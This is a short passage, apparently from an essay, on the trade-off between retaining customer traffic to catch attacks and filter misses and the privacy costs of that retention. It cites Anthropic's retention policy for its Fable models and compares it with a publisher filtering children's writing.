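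Keeping the necessary records also has drawbacks. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, then declined to run its private questions on the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again let eligible customers use the model without retention until it could offer storage in a cloud the customer controls. This choice would be harder for the publisher, because the text it would need to keep to find its gate's misses was written by children.
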